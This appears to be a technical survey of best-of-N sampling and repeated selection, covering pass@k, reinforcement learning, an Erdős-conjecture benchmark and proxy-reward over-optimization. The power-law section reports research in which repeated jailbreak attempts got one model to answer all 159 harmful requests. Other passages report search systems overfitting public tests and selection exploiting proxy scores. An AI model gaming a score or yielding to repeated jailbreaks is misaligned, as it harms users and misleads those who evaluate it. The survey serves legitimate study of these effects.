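AlphaEvolve's results are not a fair comparison, because it probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts. Its lead on the sphere problem may still reflect a real advantage of repeated selection. Gideoni and colleagues expected iterative methods to do better on problems of this type, since a language model's first answer usually doesn't extend the best known construction. But ShinkaEvolve also selects repeatedly, and it did worse than best-of-N there. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so small differences may be due to luck.

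These results also understate the value of feedback, because best-of-N was choosing among programs, and many programs of this kind are themselves searches. They repeatedly adjust a list of numbers and return the best list they find, so one-shot selection among a few hundred programs can include a lot of adaptive search within each program.

The results in other fields were mixed. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming contests about hard optimization problems, with 50 programs per method. Best-of-N matched or beat AIDE, a system built for machine-learning competitions, on only two of ten such competitions, while the sequential method did so on six. Seeing earlier attempts evidently helped in these competitions, even without selection by score.

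Systems that can select repeatedly may also do so less than their designs suggest. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of 100 iterations each, using four systems, including ShinkaEvolve. They traced each run's best program back through its parents to the starting program. The median chain had six steps on mathematical problems and four on programming contests, and most of the budget went to branches that contributed nothing to the final program.

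A single round of selection among 100 candidates allows at most about 6.6 bits. Dividing the same candidates evenly among six rounds would raise the ceiling to about 24 bits, and 100 rounds of choosing between two programs would raise it to 100. These figures are only a rough guide, since prompts can include programs from outside the chain. Pelleriti and colleagues also found that about 30 per cent of the lines of code added during a run were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in that run, so much of the searching repeated earlier work.

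Additional selection also optimizes only for what the evaluator measures. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs from the contests on private tests, using 30 combinations of run and problem. Two of the four systems had overfitted to the public tests on at least 30 per cent of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's search raised its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while OpenEvolve's search gained 1,606 on the private tests.

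### The structure that repetition needs

Some would reply that repetition helps only when the score or the variation step already contains information about where good solutions are. David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 no-free-lunch theorems support this. They show that all search methods that never score the same candidate twice perform equally well on average over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates.

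Suppose we roll a die to score each candidate the first time an adaptive search tries it. The rolls are independent, so earlier scores give no information about where to look next. However the search uses those scores, its best result after trying N different candidates is the highest of N independent rolls. It therefore has no advantage over best-of-N sampling without repeated draws.

Dawkins's program would fail in the same way if every string had a random score, with the target phrase scoring highest. The offspring of a high-scoring string would score no better than random strings, and reaching the phrase would again take something like 10⁴⁰ attempts. His program works because a string with 20 letters right scores higher than one with 19, and because small copying errors leave most letters unchanged. Dawkins warned that the example was misleading as a model of evolution, which has no distant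 target to compare each generation with.

The theorems show that structure is necessary, but not that it is rare. Nearly all of the functions they average over are too irregular to write down. There are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ ways to mark every 20-digit binary string as good or bad, and programs shorter than 10,000 bits can express fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them. Any objective a person can state is therefore highly unusual among these functions. That doesn't guarantee that search will work, since a password checker is also a short program and gives no partial credit for a close guess. Whether feedback helps on a given problem has to be tested, because an average over all functions can't settle it.

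In the weasel program, the structure is mostly in the score, which is part of the selector, so the reply doesn't support the view that the sampler supplies nearly everything. It does mean that a user with a fixed sampler and an uninformative score can't exceed the log N limit just by selecting more often.

In program search, the language model supplies some of the structure, because its edits usually produce plausible programs, while random changes to the text would mostly break them. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, is a small example of how a better sampler can reduce the number of rounds needed. It beat AlphaEvolve's reported best on a circle-packing problem within its default budget with three different commercial models, but needed 50 additional rounds with gpt-oss-20B, a smaller open model.

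People supply much of the rest. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for packing 26 circles includes expert hints, such as placing circles at the corners and edges of the square. Gideoni and colleagues found that the system reached its developers' reported result in all three runs with that prompt, and in one of three runs with a prompt that contained little expert knowledge.

Gideoni and colleagues also rewrote the uncertainty inequality problem to make it easier to optimize and allow a wider class of functions. On the original version, every method had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. On the new version, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20, an improvement about 20 times as large. None of these systems found the new formulation, because their designers fix the search space and evaluator before the search begins.

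## What more sampling buys in measured systems

Whether a system selects once or many times, its language model must write good candidates often enough for the selector to find them. Researchers measure this with *pass@k*, the share of problems in a test set that at least one of k sampled answers solves. This equals the success rate of best-of-k with a perfect selector, so no real selector can exceed it.

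For a problem that one draw solves with probability p, pass@k is the chance that k independent draws do not all fail:

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k

A model that solves a problem once in a million tries needs about 693,000 samples for an even chance of success, while a model that solves it once in a hundred tries needs only 69. Matching the better model therefore takes about 10,000 times as many samples from the weaker one, a difference of 13.3 bits.

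Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from the draws they have. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives a figure that is too low on average. If one answer out of ten is right, for example, the formula with p = 0.1 gives a pass@5 of 41 per cent. But five answers picked at random from those ten include the right one half the time. The standard estimator uses this second calculation. With c right answers among n draws, it is

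pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. When no answer is right, the estimate is zero, but the true p may not be. At 95 per cent confidence, 256 failures in a row show only that p is below about 1.2 per cent, and 10,000 failures that it is below about 0.03 per cent.

### Repeated sampling up to 10,000 draws

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from models that are now old. Their tasks included CodeContests (competitive programming), MATH (mathematics problems with a known final answer) and SWE-bench Lite (repairs to real software, checked by automatic tests).

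| Model | Task | One draw | Many draws | Number of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% | 10,000 |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% | 10,000 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% | 250 |
| All eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% | 0% | 10,000 |

With 250 draws, a much weaker model surpassed the best system at the time, which solved 43 per cent of SWE-bench Lite in one attempt. The Pythia models solved nothing on CodeContests, even with all the draws the sampling budget allowed. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little code.

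A better model could also help more than a large increase in draws. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9 per cent of the MATH problems with 100 draws each, far more than Pythia-160M solved with 10,000. Brown and colleagues plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k and found that the curves for models from the same family had similar slopes and differed mainly in horizontal position. Replacing a model with a better one from the same family therefore had roughly the same effect as multiplying the number of draws by a constant.

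Taking a few samples from one model can still cost less than taking a single sample from another. Five attempts per problem with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6 per cent of SWE-bench Lite for a total of $10.80. One attempt per problem cost $39 with GPT-4o, which solved 24.0 per cent, and $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 26.7 per cent. On CodeContests, however, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters almost always solved more problems than the version with 8 billion, given the same amount of computation.

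These figures assume that something can recognise a right answer. Programming tasks have tests, but more draws give more chances to pass an unreliable one. Brown and colleagues found inconsistent tests in 11.3 per cent of the SWE-bench Lite problems, though excluding those problems changed the results little. On MATH, they tried selecting answers without the answer key, using majority vote, a learned score, or a combination of the two. Between 100 and 10,000 draws, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's pass@k rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent, while accuracy with the selector that improved most rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

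Lucky guesses might explain part of this gap, since MATH solutions are graded only on the final answer. To see how common such guesses were, Brown and colleagues read 105 of the model's solutions that reached the right answer on easier, grade-school problems. More than 90 per cent had sound reasoning, even on problems the model rarely solved, so a better selector would have had sound reasoning to recognise.

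### How a spread of difficulty produces a power law

With 10,000 draws per problem, Gemma-2B solved 7.1 per cent of CodeContests problems. It would have solved 86 per cent if every problem had the model's average success rate of 0.02 per cent per draw, but it solved a few problems fairly often and most almost never. Average p is therefore a poor guide to what more draws will achieve.

Brown and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of pass@k is often proportional to a power of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this is puzzling because failure on a single problem should fall exponentially, much faster than any power law. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1−p)^k. They checked real data problem by problem and found the exponential fall each time.

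The power law comes from averaging over problems with different values of p. After k draws, the unsolved problems are mostly those with p below about 1/k. If the number of problems thins out gradually towards p = 0, some are always left in that range. Suppose that the density of problems near zero is C·p^(b−1), for some constants C and b. For small p, (1−p)^k is about e^(−kp), so

average failure rate ≈ ∫ C·p^(b−1)·e^(−kp) dp = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

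where Γ(b), the gamma function, doesn't depend on k. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: a power law in k with exponent b requires this distribution of difficulty near zero.

For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the average failure rate is exactly 1/(k+1). Ten draws leave 9 per cent of problems unsolved and a hundred leave 1 per cent. If all the problems had p = 0.5 instead, pass@1 would be the same, but ten draws would leave only 0.1 per cent unsolved.

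Harder problem sets have smaller exponents. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the share of problems left unsolved fell from 17.1 to 1.6 per cent as the number of draws rose from 100 to 10,000. If a power law holds between those two points, the exponent b is about 0.5, and halving the failures takes about four times as many draws.

Some systems improve faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues studied attempts to get language models to answer harmful requests that the models were trained to refuse. For most models, success improved as a power law in the number of attempts, but Llama 3 8B improved faster. Attackers got it to answer all 159 requests within the allowed number of attempts, so no group of extremely hard requests slowed its average improvement.

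This explanation also gives a way to forecast the effect of more sampling that takes less compute. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the success rates of individual problems and calculate the pass@k curve from it, instead of extending the observed curve. On simulated data, this cut the error in the exponent about tenfold. The forecast still depends on the shape of the distribution at success rates too low to have produced any successes. If the success rate is zero or vanishingly small for a tenth of the problems, the failure rate will level off at 10 per cent, however well a power law fits the earlier draws.

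Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs AI benchmarks, found signs of such levelling on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. It ran GPT-5 on the set 32 times and pooled the results with those of other models. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* concludes that more runs would probably not have raised the combined share of problems solved above 70 per cent, and that another hundred attempts would not have revealed many more problems that GPT-5 could solve. This limit applied to the models of the time. The conclusion also concerned hundreds of runs, not tens of thousands, so it doesn't conflict with the long, slow gains on MATH.

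When there have been very few draws, a second can still help. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs on the hardest part of FrontierMath. It solved four problems in both runs and eight in at least one, so counting both runs raises the score from 13 to 17 per cent. The runs used different software, which may partly explain why they solved different problems.

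### Whether reinforcement learning adds solutions

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often raises pass@1 substantially. It might do so by making solutions the base model already produces more frequent, or by finding solutions the base model would almost never write. In the first case, the base model should catch up with the trained model given enough samples.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared starting models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems with images. In the last two fields, the starting models had already had some further training. The trained models solved more problems with one draw, but the starting models typically overtook them after tens or hundreds of draws. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about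 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at 128 draws.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k. For example, suppose a base model solves problem A with probability 0.2 and problem B with probability 0.01, and training changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.0001.

| | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.5% | 96.2% |
| Trained model | 45.0% | 51.3% |

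In one training run that Yue and colleagues followed, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell, so the trained model is much better for someone who wants one answer but worse for someone who can check 256.

The trained model could have learned to solve some new problems while losing others, which wouldn't be visible in an average, so Yue and colleagues compared results on individual problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The base model also solved almost all the problems that the trained model solved. To check for lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest solvable problems. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 it answered, and the trained model to 23 of 25.

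They also measured the base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers, which reflects how improbable the tokens are on average, and concluded that the base model was highly likely to generate such answers. This evidence is weaker, because the test covered only two problems and an answer with low perplexity can still be extremely improbable as a whole. At a perplexity of 1.2, the model gives each token a probability of 1/1.2 on (geometric) average, so a text of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁹. Success in sampling depends on the total probability of all the right answers, which pass@k measures more directly.

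By contrast, the model that Yue and colleagues tested after distillation, which is training on a stronger model's written solutions, solved a larger share of problems than its base model at every number of draws. Distillation had given it information about solutions from outside the base model, as training on human text does.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, depends on right answers that the model itself produces. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* observes that a problem with no right answer among the draws provides no successful reasoning to reinforce. Yue and colleagues used batches of eight answers per problem in their training experiments. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a batch of eight has only a 0.8 per cent chance of containing a right answer. Over a hundred such batches, the chance of at least one success rises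 to 55 per cent, and reinforcing that success could make the next one more likely. Longer training could therefore make rare solutions easier to sample, if it doesn't suppress them first.

Several papers argue that reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites *ProRL* (2025), which argues this for prolonged training, and *QuestA* (2025), which seeks the same result by adding material to the questions. The curriculum paper proposes testing such claims by checking whether the trained model solves problems that the base model fails to solve with the same large number of draws. Passing this test would show a gain for anyone using best-of-N, but it wouldn't show that the base model could never have found those solutions, because its success rate on a problem could still be 1 per cent after 256 failures.

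The most recent evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained two small Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning and tested them on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They also built a hybrid of each trained model and its base model. At every position, the hybrid compares the two models' most likely next tokens. If they differ, as they do about 4 per cent of the time in the smaller pair, it uses the trained model's token. Otherwise, it samples from the base model.

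| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B base | 10.3% | 20.8% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| 4B trained | 19.8% | 29.6% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| 4B hybrid | 19.0% | 29.7% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |
| 8B base | 19.8% | 27.3% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 58.1% | 68.3% |
| 8B trained | 28.3% | 42.6% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 60.6% | 66.8% |
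| 8B hybrid | 27.2% | 40.3% | 51.7% | 58.3% | 64.2% | 72.5% |

One draw from the smaller trained model solved about as many problems as four from its base model, so the training was worth about 2 bits. At 64 draws from the trained model, the base model matched it with 128, so the training was worth only 1 bit. By 256 draws the advantage had disappeared, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

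With 256 draws, the smaller hybrid led its trained model by 6.1 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0). It led the base model by 5.9 points, but that interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7, so the gain could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also tried choosing between the base and trained models at random for each whole answer, with the trained model writing 92 per cent of them. This gave almost the same pass@1 as the hybrid but a pass@256 of only 61.5 per cent.

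Training may therefore have taught the model useful choices that its own pass@256 doesn't fully reflect. Among 16 answers to a problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, the trained model 3.2 and the hybrid 9.7. The lost variety could explain why the trained model gained so little from more samples, although Zhang and colleagues say they have not established this. The hybrid also has to run both models at every step, so its advantage would be smaller if all the models were given equal compute.

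A comparison with power sampling tested whether the training had only made likely answers more likely. Power sampling does this without training, by drawing answers with probability proportional to a power of their probability under the base model, here the fourth. With the smaller model, it scored 9.6 per cent on the 2024 AIME problems and 13.8 per cent on the 2025 ones, while the trained model scored about 23 per cent on both. Uniform sharpening therefore doesn't explain the trained model's results, at least with these settings, though training may still have selectively raised the probability of right answers that the base model already wrote occasionally.

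Some of the improvement needed very little information. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised pass@1 from 10.0 to 13.2 per cent, about a third of the gain from training. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate how the trained model checks its work, lowered pass@1 to 4.5 per cent, so the trained model's choices seem to help because of where it makes them.

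For ordinary training runs on small models, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly raises the frequency of solutions the base model can already produce. Neither Yue and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake the base model.

### Coverage when the score is imperfect

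Pass@k counts every right answer as equally good and assumes a perfect selector. Neither condition holds in most uses of best-of-N. Theorists argue that coverage then determines how well it works, though they disagree about how to measure coverage.

Suppose we want the output to follow a target distribution T, such as that of an excellent writer. Since selection can raise an output's probability from P(x) to at most N·P(x), it must fall short by at least the difference wherever T(x) is greater. The total shortfall is at least

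Σ max(0, T(x) − N·P(x))

and no selector can get closer to T than this in total variation. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use this quantity to measure coverage. It is never larger than the coverage profile of Chen and colleagues, which does not subtract N·P(x).

Suppose the target gives answer A with probability 0.9 and answer B with probability 0.1. The sampler writes A once in a hundred tries and B once in a million, and everything else it writes is bad. With 1,000 draws, selection can match the target's probability for A. It can raise B's probability to at most 0.001, which is 0.099 short of the target, but this matters little to a user who is happy with A.

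Huang and colleagues, whose earlier analysis Sriraman and Block revisit, measure the distance from sampler to target by chi-squared divergence. In this example the divergence is about 10,080, nearly all of it due to B, because chi-squared squares the target's probabilities before dividing by the sampler's. A single answer that the sampler rarely produces can therefore make coverage look very poor, even when the target also gives that answer a low probability.

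Huang and colleagues assumed that the squared error between the proxy score and the true reward is small when averaged over the sampler's outputs. Under this assumption, best-of-N performs reasonably well if the target is close enough to the sampler, but not optimally. Increasing N can also make the results worse, because selection favours outputs whose proxy scores are too high. They proposed a modified selector that penalises outputs the sampler rarely produces, and proved that it is optimal in their setting. When answers are either right or wrong, they found that ordinary best-of-N is already optimal with a well-chosen N.

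Sriraman and Block change both the assumption and the goal. They note that squared error depends on the scale of the score, whereas best-of-N uses only the order, and that people usually train scores on comparisons between pairs of answers, so the size of the true reward may not have a clear meaning. They therefore measure how often the score ranks the worse of two sampled answers higher, and they judge the result by its win rate. They prove that, by these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal and the modified selector of Huang and colleagues can be much worse.

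The two results are compatible because win rate can stay high while average reward falls. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is disastrous and the proxy score ranks it first. The score then misranks only about two in 10,000 pairs of answers, so it looks excellent. Best-of-1,000 still returns the disastrous answer in about 9.5 per cent of runs. This lowers the win rate by at most 9.5 percentage points, but it can lower the average reward by any amount, depending on how bad the answer is. Win rate may be the right goal for everyday writing, but it is a poor one when a rare mistake could do great harm.

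Sriraman and Block agree that best-of-N gets worse when N is too large, and they propose their own selector, whose guarantee does not weaken as N grows. Neither analysis gives a reason to replace best-of-N on pass-or-fail tasks, which make up most repeated-sampling experiments.

### Open Erdős problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a test published by Epoch AI in September 2026, contains 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. A system had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The checker is very reliable, so the results depend almost entirely on whether the system can produce a proof.

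Five models had one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, and the number solved at least once rose to five.

| Problem | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
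| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

The original run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each problem solved. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, so the three additional solutions cost around $67,000 each, although some of that money went on solving the same problems again. Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 other problems, between two and five on each, without solving any. This pattern is expected if p varies widely, with a few problems solved every time, a few solved sometimes, and most not solved within the budget. But three failures are weak evidence about any single problem, because they are compatible at 95 per cent confidence with a success rate of up to 63 per cent.

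The rise from two to five may not be due to more draws alone, because the additional attempts also had larger budgets and varied agent set-ups. Every solution to problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so no attempt solved any of them within the original limit. Longer attempts may have mattered more than repeated ones. A long attempt is also an adaptive search, unlike a single draw in best-of-N, because the agent can test a partial proof, read the errors and revise it.

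In the original run, the software charged Astra's work at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the real prices, which excluded a disproof of problem 1. But when Astra had actually spent $300, its budget tool still showed about $140 left, and Astra might have paced its work differently with the right figure.

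Comparing the models is simpler because they all had the same limits, but one attempt per problem isn't enough to show how much better the newer sampler is. Astra solved problem 74 six times out of six, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed on its only attempt. That failure is consistent with a success rate of one in two, which would make the improvement worth 1 bit, or one in a hundred, which would make it worth 6.6 bits.

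Earlier models can sometimes do more than their first results suggested. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro was the first to solve an open problem, and that three other models then solved it at least some of the time in Epoch AI's tests. *Dumbo Could Already Fly*, an essay in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, argues that another AI result, a solution to an Erdős problem, could reflect a large search or better prompting, and that showing a better model was responsible would require testing earlier models on the same problem.

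Requiring a Lean proof also lowers every model's success rate by an unknown amount, because a model may find the right argument and fail to formalise it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem that took 18 pages as an ordinary proof and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A newer model might therefore score higher because it is better at mathematics, at writing Lean or at both.

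By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. The page doesn't list how many attempts outside groups made, so it can't show how much of the progress came from better models and how much from more sampling. Telling them apart would require running old and new models many times on every problem, with the same agent and the same budget for each attempt. Adamczewski and Bloom say they would welcome a systematic study of how the number of solutions grows with the budget and the number of attempts.

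## How much a few nats of selection can change

A Lean proof either passes the checker or fails, but most scores vary by degree. A system could therefore stay within a few nats of its sampler and still produce much better or much worse results. Whether it can depends mainly on how often the sampler produces outputs with extreme scores.

### The ceiling for light-tailed scores

We call a score *light-tailed* here if its extreme values are no more common than those of a normal distribution. More exactly, let R be the score of a single draw and μ its average. The score is light-tailed if some σ exists such that the average of e^(t(R−μ)) is at most e^(t²σ²/2) for every t. For a normal distribution, σ is the standard deviation.

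Mroueh proved that for such a score, no change to the sampler can raise the average by more than

gain ≤ σ√(2·KL)

The proof starts from a general inequality: for any function f, the average of f under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under P. Putting f = t(R−μ) and dividing by t gives

gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every positive t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2·KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2·KL).

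Ten nats can therefore raise the average by at most 4.5 standard deviations. The first nat can add at most 1.41 and the tenth only 0.23, even though best-of-N needs about 38,000 more draws to go from nine nats to ten. The bound also covers reinforcement learning, so a better algorithm can't exceed it. Mroueh points out that raising the bound requires a sampler whose scores have heavier tails.

The next table shows how much the tail matters by giving the average gain from best-of-N, in standard deviations, for three score distributions. In the last column, the share of draws that score above r is 1/r³ for every r above 1.

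| Draws, N | KL in nats | Light-tailed ceiling | Normal scores | Exponential scores | Scores with a 1/r³ tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.67 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 | 4.19 | 5.53 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 | 6.49 | 13.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.47 | 4.27 | 10.6 | 59.5 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 5.06 | 4.86 | 13.4 | 155 |

With normal scores, best-of-N comes close to the ceiling. Exponential scores are outside the light-tailed case, and each further nat adds about one standard deviation. Mroueh's bound for such tails has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence. With the 1/r³ tail, the gain grows roughly as the cube root of N, so with a thousand times as many draws it eventually becomes ten times as large. The KL divergence in each row is the same for all three distributions.

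Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a more extreme result. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential, as the 1/r³ tail does. For such a score, some change to the sampler can raise the average as high as you like while keeping the KL divergence as close to zero as you like. In our example, scores above a million have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Raising that probability to one in 10,000 lifts the average score by about 150, or 173 standard deviations, with a KL divergence of only 0.003 nats.

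Best-of-N would need at least 10¹⁴ draws to make that change, but a training method that limits only the KL divergence has no such restriction.

### A gold score and its proxies

So far we have assumed that the selector uses the score we care about. Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment on what happens when it uses a proxy. Human judgements were too expensive to collect on the scale they needed, so they replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, a language model with 6 billion parameters trained to score answers. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to predict its choices. In the main experiments, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote the candidates, the proxy picked a winner, and the gold model's score served as the measure of the winner's true quality.

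With d = √KL, the gain in gold score from best-of-N followed the curve

gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants for each proxy. Their test at 60,000 draws confirmed the formula. At first, the gain grows in proportion to √KL, as the ceiling does. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak.

With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.25 standard deviations above the sampler's average. The peak is at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws. With 60,000 draws the gain is still 1.16. Losing all of it would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion draws. Selection requires many draws, and it is hard to over-optimize very far by selection alone, because the number of nats grows only logarithmically with the number of draws.

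Larger proxies did better, and β fell smoothly as their size increased. A larger sampler, with 6 billion parameters, wrote better answers before selection and gained less from it, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the gold score's fall after its peak mainly to selection reaching answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selection would increase both in proportion to their variances, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall.

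If a proxy score is never more than ε away from the gold score, the gains in the two scores differ by less than 2ε, however many draws the selector makes. Mroueh gives a version of this result for best-of-N. But such a bound is hard to guarantee for every text a language model might write.

### The nats that reinforcement learning spends

Gao and colleagues also optimized the same proxies by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach a given gold score, and its gold score began to fall at a much higher divergence. They explain that best-of-N stays close to the original sampler, whereas each step of reinforcement learning changes the model left by the previous step. The KL divergence from reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

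They concluded from this that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization done by different methods. It gives clean, predictable curves within one method, but comparisons between methods can mislead because some changes use up nats without affecting the score. Suppose training teaches a model to open every answer with a greeting that it used to write once in a thousand answers. That change uses 6.9 nats, as much as choosing the best of about 2,700 answers, and it may not improve the answers at all. A small but well-aimed change, on the other hand, can alter behaviour a great deal while using very few nats.

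Best-of-N and reinforcement learning looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score. At first, reinforcement learning had to raise the proxy score further to get the same gold score, but it eventually reached a higher peak gold score. Best-of-N got more from each nat in these experiments, but that doesn't mean it gives the better final result.

A common safeguard in reinforcement learning is a penalty on KL divergence. In this experiment, the penalty raised the proxy score achieved at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. It affected the gold score much as stopping training early did. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

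They suggest that collecting fresh judgements and retraining the proxy along the way would help more. If the curve's constants stay the same and the distances d add up across rounds, k rounds raise the final gold score by β·d·log k. They didn't test this, and it can't hold for unlimited rounds.

### What the 2026 revision changes

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons used to train a proxy, but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. For normally distributed rewards, they prove that

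gain ≤ σ√(2·min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The new term comes from a counting argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. In this model, the data contain no information about any other answer, so the most anyone can do is pick the best of those 2pM. The amount of selection the data can support therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, just as the amount of selection applied grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Selection beyond the limit set by the data gains nothing, and raising that limit by one bit takes about twice as many comparisons.

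Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached for any N. This peak rose in line with √log M, which increases by only 40 per cent as M goes from 600 to 300,000.

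The evidence for the exact formula is weaker than the evidence for slow growth. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and one based on log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the two fitted almost equally well. When the labels were noisy, with about a third of them reversed, log M fitted that proxy slightly better. For larger proxies trained on clean labels, √log M fitted better. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse throughout.

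The best number of draws should increase as the proxy learns from more comparisons, so the earlier curves do not show a fixed optimum for best-of-N or for a given proxy size. But p is hard to measure, and the theory treats each answer's reward as independent of the others, whereas a real proxy learns by generalising between similar answers. Aouad and colleagues also used no human judges, and they approximated the ideal result of reinforcement learning by reweighting the 8,192 answers instead of training models.

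### When the error has a heavy tail

With the heavy-tailed scores in the earlier table, a few more draws found something far better. If the heavy tail belongs to the proxy's error, the same draws find very large errors. Kwa and colleagues study a proxy score U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an independent error. If both have light tails and V has no upper limit, optimizing U with a weaker and weaker KL penalty raises V without limit. If X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, selecting for ever higher U eventually leaves V no better than the sampler's average, because extreme totals then come mostly from very large errors, and answers with such errors are usually of ordinary quality.

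They tried this with best-of-N on artificial scores, with N from 1 to 65,536 and 100 trials for each setting. The true value had twice the standard deviation of the error, except when the error's variance was infinite.

| Distribution of the error | What happened to the true value as N grew |
|---|---|
| Normal | It kept rising |
| Lognormal or Student's t | It rose and then fell, in five of six cases from around N = 100 to 1,000 |
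| Lévy, with infinite variance | It never rose significantly above the sampler's average |

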